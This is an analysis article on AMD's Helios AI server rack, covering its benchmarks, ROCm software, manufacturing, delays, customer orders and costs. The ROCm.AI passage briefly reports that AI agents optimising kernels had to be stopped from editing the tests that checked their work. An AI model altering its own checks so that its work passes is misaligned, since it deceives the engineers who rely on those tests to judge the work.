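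Nvidia's score will also improve. HardverFokusz.hu reports that software alone made some Nvidia systems up to 1.6 times faster between the last two rounds. The gain on DeepSeek-R1 seems to have been much smaller, since the listed result for 288 GB300 GPUs rose by only 8 percent, to 2,705,130 tokens per second. Vera Rubin is newer and probably has more room to improve, as Helios probably does too.

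Outside the benchmark, the cloud company CoreWeave has published its own measurements of Vera Rubin NVL72 and claims ten times as many tokens per megawatt as with Nvidia's Blackwell generation. CoreWeave has an interest in the result because it rents out Nvidia's hardware, but it is a customer running the machine in its own data centre. The published performance figures for Helios still come from AMD.

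### What ROCm contributes

All these results depend on ROCm, AMD's open-source software for its GPUs and its answer to Nvidia's CUDA. Developers mostly write AI models in a framework such as PyTorch, which describes the calculations without specifying how a particular chip should do them. ROCm supplies the rest:

- Its libraries contain *kernels*, small programs that carry out one operation on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication.
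- A compiler turns kernels into the chip's own instructions.
- The runtime loads them, assigns memory and starts them in the right order.
- A communication library called RCCL moves data between GPUs, ideally while they are calculating something else.

A poorly written kernel can waste most of a chip's computing power. It might fetch the same data twice, use tiles that don't fit in local memory, or leave the matrix units idle during a transfer. AMD (2026) reports that the MI355X became more than 100 times faster on the model DeepSeek V4 in less than a month, without any change to the hardware. This is an achievement, but it is equally a warning to early users, because a gain that large is possible only when the first version is very slow.

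Gains on more mature software are smaller. Shan and colleagues cite AMD's estimate that its tuned kernels add 8 to 20 percent to a single server's output. AMD claims that ROCm.AI, a new set of tools, runs inference an average of 3.3 times as fast as ROCm 7 on identical hardware, according to StorageReview. Even a fraction of that gain would exceed the 15 percent difference between the two racks' peak performance.

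ROCm.AI relies on AI agents for much of the work. One of its tools, Hyperloom, finds the slowest kernels in a program, has agents rewrite them and keeps a new version only if the whole program runs faster. In a demonstration at the launch, it raised output on the model MiniMax M3 by 38 percent. AMD had to stop the agents from editing the tests that check their work, and Shan and colleagues found that one tool had at first been timing the original kernel instead of the agent's.

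#### New chip, new kernels

The MI455X requires AMD to rewrite and retest more kernels than most new GPUs do, because it uses smaller thread groups and a different instruction set. Nvidia's task is easier because Rubin's instructions closely resemble Blackwell's.

Shan and colleagues examined the public code for Helios in July and found it very uneven. PyTorch had basic support for the MI455X chip, but only in a version of ROCm that AMD hadn't released. Kernels for individual operations were arriving quickly. SGLang, a popular program for serving models to users, had a nightly version for the chip, but it had no automated tests. AMD had planned to have these tests for both SGLang and its rival vLLM by the July launch, but the date had slipped to October.

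The biggest gap in the Helios software was *wide expert parallelism*, which spreads a model's experts over many GPUs. No layer of the software could do this in July, although it is the obvious way to use a rack of 72 connected GPUs. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts, so each GPU holds 32 when the model runs on eight GPUs, but only four when it runs on 64. Holding fewer experts leaves each GPU more memory for caches and lets the system gather enough users to keep each expert busy. Nvidia reports up to 2.28 times the output per GPU from this method on a related model.

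The missing piece was probably small. MoRI, AMD's library for sending tokens to experts, already supported the new chip's thread groups, but SGLang was still using an older part of the library. Shan and colleagues expected wide expert parallelism to work once AMD connected the two. They were more worried that five or six engineers were responsible for MoRI's entire plan for the second half of 2026, and that AMD's developers kept losing access to the GPU clusters they needed for testing.

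Speed also doesn't help if the answers are wrong. On the MI355X, DeepSeek-R1 in one configuration scored about 94 percent on a set of school math problems at most batch sizes, but about 80 percent when it handled 64 requests at once. An earlier form of this bug produced fluent text but scored zero. AMD fixed that form in June but declined to prioritize the rest.

Despite all this, Shan and colleagues now give AMD a "great chance of success", though they once put its chance of catching Nvidia at zero. The October result supports their optimism, since a GPU with badly broken software couldn't generate 21,333 tokens per second. It doesn't show whether wide expert parallelism works on Helios, because DeepSeek-R1 fits on one MI455X. A trillion-parameter model would be a better test, preferably in MLPerf's Server scenario, where AMD would have to spread the experts over several GPUs and still answer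 on time.

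## From the January preview to working racks

In January 2026, AMD promised Helios for the second half of the year. It launched the rack in July, and by early November it had named five large customers with racks running. AMD has not said how many racks those customers have, so it is still hard to judge how fast AMD and its partners can make racks.

### Who builds the racks

AMD designs the main chips and the reference rack, and other companies build and sell racks based on them. At the launch, AMD named Bull, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro as sellers, and Sanmina and Wiwynn as manufacturing partners. By November, Dell had joined the list.

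AMD gained much of its rack expertise by buying ZT Systems, which built servers and racks for large cloud operators. The Next Platform's *AMD Says “Helios” Racks And MI400 Series GPUs On Track* (2026) puts the price of the August 2024 deal at $4.9 billion. AMD kept the engineers and sold the factories to Sanmina for $3 billion in autumn 2025, because it didn't want to manufacture servers itself. The Next Platform is "reasonably certain" that Sanmina builds the first Helios racks. The industry calls such a company a *new product introduction* partner, because it works out how to assemble a new design before others build it in quantity.

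A rack reaches its user in roughly five steps:

1. TSMC makes the processor chips and packages the GPUs with HBM4 from the memory makers.
2. A builder tests the parts and assembles the compute and switch trays.
3. It installs the trays, power shelves and cable cartridges in the frame, then tests the whole rack.
4. The rack, which weighs more than three tonnes, travels to the data centre. AMD tests the shipping process in advance to make sure that a rack can survive the journey.
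5. The customer connects power, coolant and networks, and runs its own models before trusting the rack with real work.

Doug Huang, a co-founder of ZT Systems who now runs AMD's platform engineering, said the company overlaps these steps. Before the processors existed, his engineers put hot plates in their place to test the fit and the cooling. Overlapping the steps saves months, but a fault that appears late can affect trays that a factory has already built.

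### Where a rack can get stuck

A Helios rack needs 576 compute dies, 864 stacks of HBM4, 18 CPUs, 12 switch chips and thousands of cables. A shortage of any one can delay the whole rack.

The compute dies and the CPUs both depend on TSMC's 2-nanometre process. AMD is the first company to ship data-centre chips made on this process, according to Shan and colleagues, so it had no earlier product to learn from. The GPUs also need space on TSMC's advanced packaging lines.

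Memory is the largest order by number of parts. At 246 kilowatts per rack, one gigawatt of Helios racks would need about 3.5 million HBM4 stacks, and Nvidia is also buying HBM4. Shan and colleagues report that memory makers have solved their problems reaching Nvidia's higher speed, and that a limited supply could equip more GPUs with the new MI450X, which has a third less memory.

AMD depends on Broadcom for switch chips because no other company sells a suitable one. Broadcom also supplies the retimers. If a link fails during testing, engineers from several companies may have to work out whose part is at fault. Nvidia designs its own switches and has fewer outside companies to consult.

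#### Cheap cables in an expensive rack

Shan and colleagues consider rack assembly one of the two main risks to AMD's plans, along with the shortage of GPUs for its software developers. Each compute tray has up to 12 cables between its GPUs and network chips, squeezed in beside coolant tubes and power cables. Each switch tray has another 1,728. Any of these cables can come loose or be damaged during assembly. Nvidia had similar trouble with its GB200 and GB300 racks and eliminated cables from the trays in Vera Rubin. By the time Nvidia announced the change, AMD could no longer redesign Helios in the same way.

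Up to 85 percent of the connections between GPUs and switches need retimers, which comes to more than 550 retimers per rack. That count is consistent with eight lanes per retimer, since 85 percent of the rack's 5,184 lanes is about 4,400. Technicians have to tune the retimers when they first start a rack, which Shan and colleagues describe as very tedious. They blame weak transmitting and receiving circuits in AMD's GPU. The retimers look more like a necessity than the safety margin AMD calls them, since most of the links need them.

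Shan and colleagues estimate that the cables and connectors cost $68,928 per rack, less than 1.5 percent of the rack's estimated price. A fault in them can still delay delivery of a machine that costs millions.

#### The customer's own tests

A rack that passes the builder's tests may still have trouble running a customer's software. In July, Meta was still testing its workloads on Helios. Getting a model to run can be quick. Tom Brown, head of compute at the AI company Anthropic, said he had used its Claude model to get Anthropic's inference software working on AMD hardware over a weekend. Proving that the software runs reliably on thousands of GPUs takes much longer.

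### The delay that AMD denied

In February 2026, SemiAnalysis predicted that Helios would be late. The Next Platform quoted the prediction from a subscribers' report on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's benchmark for AI inference. SemiAnalysis expected engineering samples and low-volume production in the second half of 2026, but the "mass production ramp and first production tokens" only by the second quarter of 2027. "Production tokens" presumably means text that a model generates for real users rather than in a test.

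The report blamed unspecified manufacturing delays. Wccftech's *The race for the best AI infrastructure heats up* adds that Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, pointed to difficulties with the 2-nanometre process. According to a separate rumour, the rack had a heat problem.

Anush Elangovan, who leads AMD's software development, replied on X that the assessment was wrong. Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays* quotes him as saying "On target for 2H 2026". HotHardware's *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch* pointed out that this didn't necessarily contradict SemiAnalysis. Elangovan had promised "shipments", which in the chip industry can mean anything from a few samples to a large deployment, and SemiAnalysis also expected some racks in 2026.

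On a call with investors, Forrest Norrod, the head of AMD's data-centre business, denied any significant heat problem and said he fully expected Helios to reach high volume before the end of 2026. His statement contradicts the SemiAnalysis forecast.

The Next Platform also doubted the report because AMD had not mentioned a delay when it published its results on 3 February, and concealing one that mattered to investors could have got the company into trouble with the US securities regulator. This is a fair argument against a delay that AMD already knew about, but, as The Next Platform acknowledges, one could have arisen after that date.

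Some later coverage presented the forecast as fact. The Next Web's *AMD’s Helios puts 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of HBM4*, published in mid-2026, reported that engineering samples would ship in the second half of the year and mass production would begin in the second quarter of 2027. It named no source for these dates, which match those from SemiAnalysis, so it shouldn't count as a second, independent report of a delay. It also simplified the original claim by leaving out the low-volume production that SemiAnalysis had predicted for 2026, which gave the impression that only samples would ship that year.

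In July, two days after the launch, Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called the MI455X the most advanced chip in production and now blamed the slow start on the rack's cables and connectors. They still expected Vera Rubin to produce text at scale before Helios.

### What AMD delivered, and when

| Stage | What it means | Date for Helios |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | AMD describes the product | June 2025, with a working date of 2026 |
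| Launch | AMD formally introduces the finished product | 23 July 2026 |
| Production | factories make it for sale | declared on 23 July 2026 |
| Shipment | paid deliveries leave the factory | third quarter of 2026 |
| First operation | customers run their own models on it | by 3 November 2026 |
| Volume deployment | customers run it in large numbers | no public evidence by early December 2026 |

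When AMD declared full production in July, it didn't say how many racks the factories were making. The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) reported that shipments would begin by the end of the third quarter. "Full production" means that a factory is making the final product but doesn't specify a rate, so it is compatible with the slow start that Shan and colleagues described. AMD's wording was even looser in its 4 August results, where it said that nine named customers and others were already deploying Helios, although few if any racks can have reached them by then.

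#### The third quarter

The best evidence on shipments comes from AMD's call with analysts on 3 November. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, quotes Lisa Su as saying that AMD had started shipping the MI455X, a GPU that builders still had to assemble into racks, "in volume" during the third quarter. Hsiao (2026), in *AMD expands server CPU ambitions*, reports that the call also covered the first revenue shipments of complete Helios systems, meaning systems that customers pay for rather than samples.

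Su also said that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first racks online and were running their latest models and workloads on them. Her statement weakens SemiAnalysis's prediction about the first production tokens but doesn't quite disprove it. A customer can run its latest model on a new rack for weeks before using it to serve users, and Su didn't specify which of the five, if any, were already doing that.

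Meta is the only customer whose own account has appeared in the coverage. Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, reports that Meta announced in late October that its first racks were running. He calls them "Helion" racks, which is probably a slip, since the passage is about Helios and Helion is a different AMD product that contains only CPUs. It isn't clear whether Meta's racks have the standard MI455X or the smaller custom version that makes up most of its orders.

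#### The big server makers

Su expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter, when HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and others would begin shipping. The first racks at the five customers therefore probably came from another company, most likely Sanmina, which fits The Next Platform's guess from February.

Supermicro began shipping Helios systems in early November, according to Peddie. It is less clear whether HPE has started. The headline of a 2 December EconoTimes article, *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking*, suggests that it has, but the article describes HPE only as "slated" to ship and notes that HPE has published no timetable for its first order. The article may rely on old material, since it gives the rack's memory bandwidth as 1.4 petabytes per second, a figure AMD had replaced by July. HPE could therefore have begun shipping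 by 2 December without EconoTimes knowing.

In January, Su said only that Helios would arrive later in 2026, and AMD kept that promise. It launched Helios in July, delivered paid systems in the third quarter, and had customers using them two months before the end of the year. Norrod's promise of high volume was harder to meet, and with less than four weeks left in the year, the company had not published anything that would show whether it had kept it.

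### Gigawatts on order

AI companies now measure large orders by the electricity the machines will use. At 246 kilowatts per rack, a gigawatt is enough for about 4,070 Helios racks, or 293,000 GPUs. If the gigawatt also has to cover cooling and other overheads, it is enough for about 3,600 racks in the efficient building that Schneider Electric designed with AMD. The announcements don't specify whether their gigawatt figures include these overheads.

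| Customer | Commitment | Planned start | Approximate Helios racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 GW of AMD GPUs, the first gigawatt from the MI450 series | second half of 2026 | 4,070 for the first gigawatt |
| Anthropic | up to 2 GW of MI455X GPUs | first half of 2027 for the first gigawatt | up to 8,130 |
| Oracle | 50,000 GPUs initially | third quarter of 2026 | 690 |

The results AMD published in November 2025 describe the OpenAI and Oracle plans. AMD announced Anthropic's commitment in July 2026, and TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* gives the starting date. AMD's launch release describes Meta's plans as "gigawatt-scale" but gives no number.

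These dates are for the start of deployment, so a customer can meet them with a few racks. OpenAI's first gigawatt could begin on time in 2026 and still take most of 2027 to complete. In July, OpenAI said it would start bringing Helios online in the fourth quarter and speed up deployment during 2027. Anthropic's first racks were running well before its first gigawatt was due to begin, which suggests they were for testing and early use.

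Some of the demand from Microsoft and OpenAI may also be counted twice in the customer list. Microsoft skipped the two generations of AMD GPUs after the MI300X because of unreliable memory and poor software, according to Shan and colleagues. Its return is a good sign for AMD, but they believe OpenAI will be the main user of the Helios racks in Microsoft's cloud.

Meta's future orders are uncertain for another reason. Its recommendation teams chose the smaller custom GPU before the company set up TBD Lab, its group for advanced language models. Shan and colleagues expect TBD Lab to prefer Nvidia's Rubin unless AMD persuades Meta to buy the full MI455X.

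#### Who pays for whom

AMD is helping to finance some of its customers. Wheatley reports that it has committed $5 billion to Anthropic and invested $1 billion in Meta. OpenAI and Meta also have agreements that entitle them to AMD shares as they buy more computing power. Shan and colleagues calculate that if AMD's share price reaches $600 and these two customers buy enough hardware, the shares could be worth up to 105 percent of what they pay for it.

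Even with a 105 percent rebate, the customer pays AMD for the hardware. The rebate comes in AMD shares, which leaves the other shareholders owning a smaller part of the company. If the share price stays below the target, the customer gets less. These agreements make the orders weaker evidence that Helios is the best machine for the money, since a customer with a large enough rebate might accept a slower machine.

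### What a rack costs

AMD hasn't published a price for Helios. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts the cost at $5 million to $5.5 million per rack, or $69,000 to $76,000 per GPU, including its share of the other equipment. It isn't clear who made this estimate. It could also be for a different configuration, because the article, published three days before the launch, lists 256-core CPUs and the standard rack has 96-core ones.

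At that price, a gigawatt of racks would cost $20 billion to $22 billion, excluding the building and the network between racks. Anthropic's full two gigawatts would cost $41 billion to $45 billion, so AMD's $5 billion investment equals 11 or 12 percent of that potential cost.

Vultr, a cloud company, ordered $1.2 billion of Helios systems from HPE, according to EconoTimes. That would buy 218 to 240 racks if Vultr spent all of it on them. The order can't confirm the estimate, though, because it also includes networking equipment and software, and neither company has published the number of racks. Peddie mentions one other public contract, worth €387.8 million, for the LUMI-AI supercomputer in Finland. That system uses the MI430X instead of the MI455X, and the contract doesn't specify a number of GPUs.

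### The fourth-quarter ramp

AMD forecast total fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, up from $13.38 billion in the third quarter. Dina (2026) reports in *AMD earnings* that this would put AMD ahead of Intel for the first time.

The $3.6 billion increase gives a rough idea of how many more racks AMD may be planning to supply. If all of it came from Helios and AMD received the full estimated price, it would cover 660 to 720 racks, about a sixth of OpenAI's first gigawatt. The real number could be lower because AMD's server CPUs are also selling very well, or higher because builders keep part of the price and PC sales are weak. AMD doesn't publish separate GPU sales figures, so its next results may not show which is right.

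The plans for 2027 are much larger. An analyst on the November call referred to roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments that year, and Su replied that AMD already knew which data centres the GPUs would go to. If all 3 gigawatts were Helios racks, the builders would have to finish about 12,200, or 33 a day, compared with fewer than eight a day for an extra 700 racks in the fourth quarter. Some of the 3 gigawatts may go to Meta's custom version or to the next generation, Helios 500, whose MI500 GPUs AMD also plans to release in 2027.

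After meeting TSMC and other suppliers in Taiwan in October, Su said AMD had secured wafers, packaging, memory and other key parts for a substantial increase in production. Wccftech's *AMD Has Begun Sampling MI450 GPUs* reported that customers' forecasts had exceeded AMD's original plans before production began. Since demand and chip supply appear to be in place, the limit in 2027 may well be how fast factories can assemble and test the heavily cabled racks.
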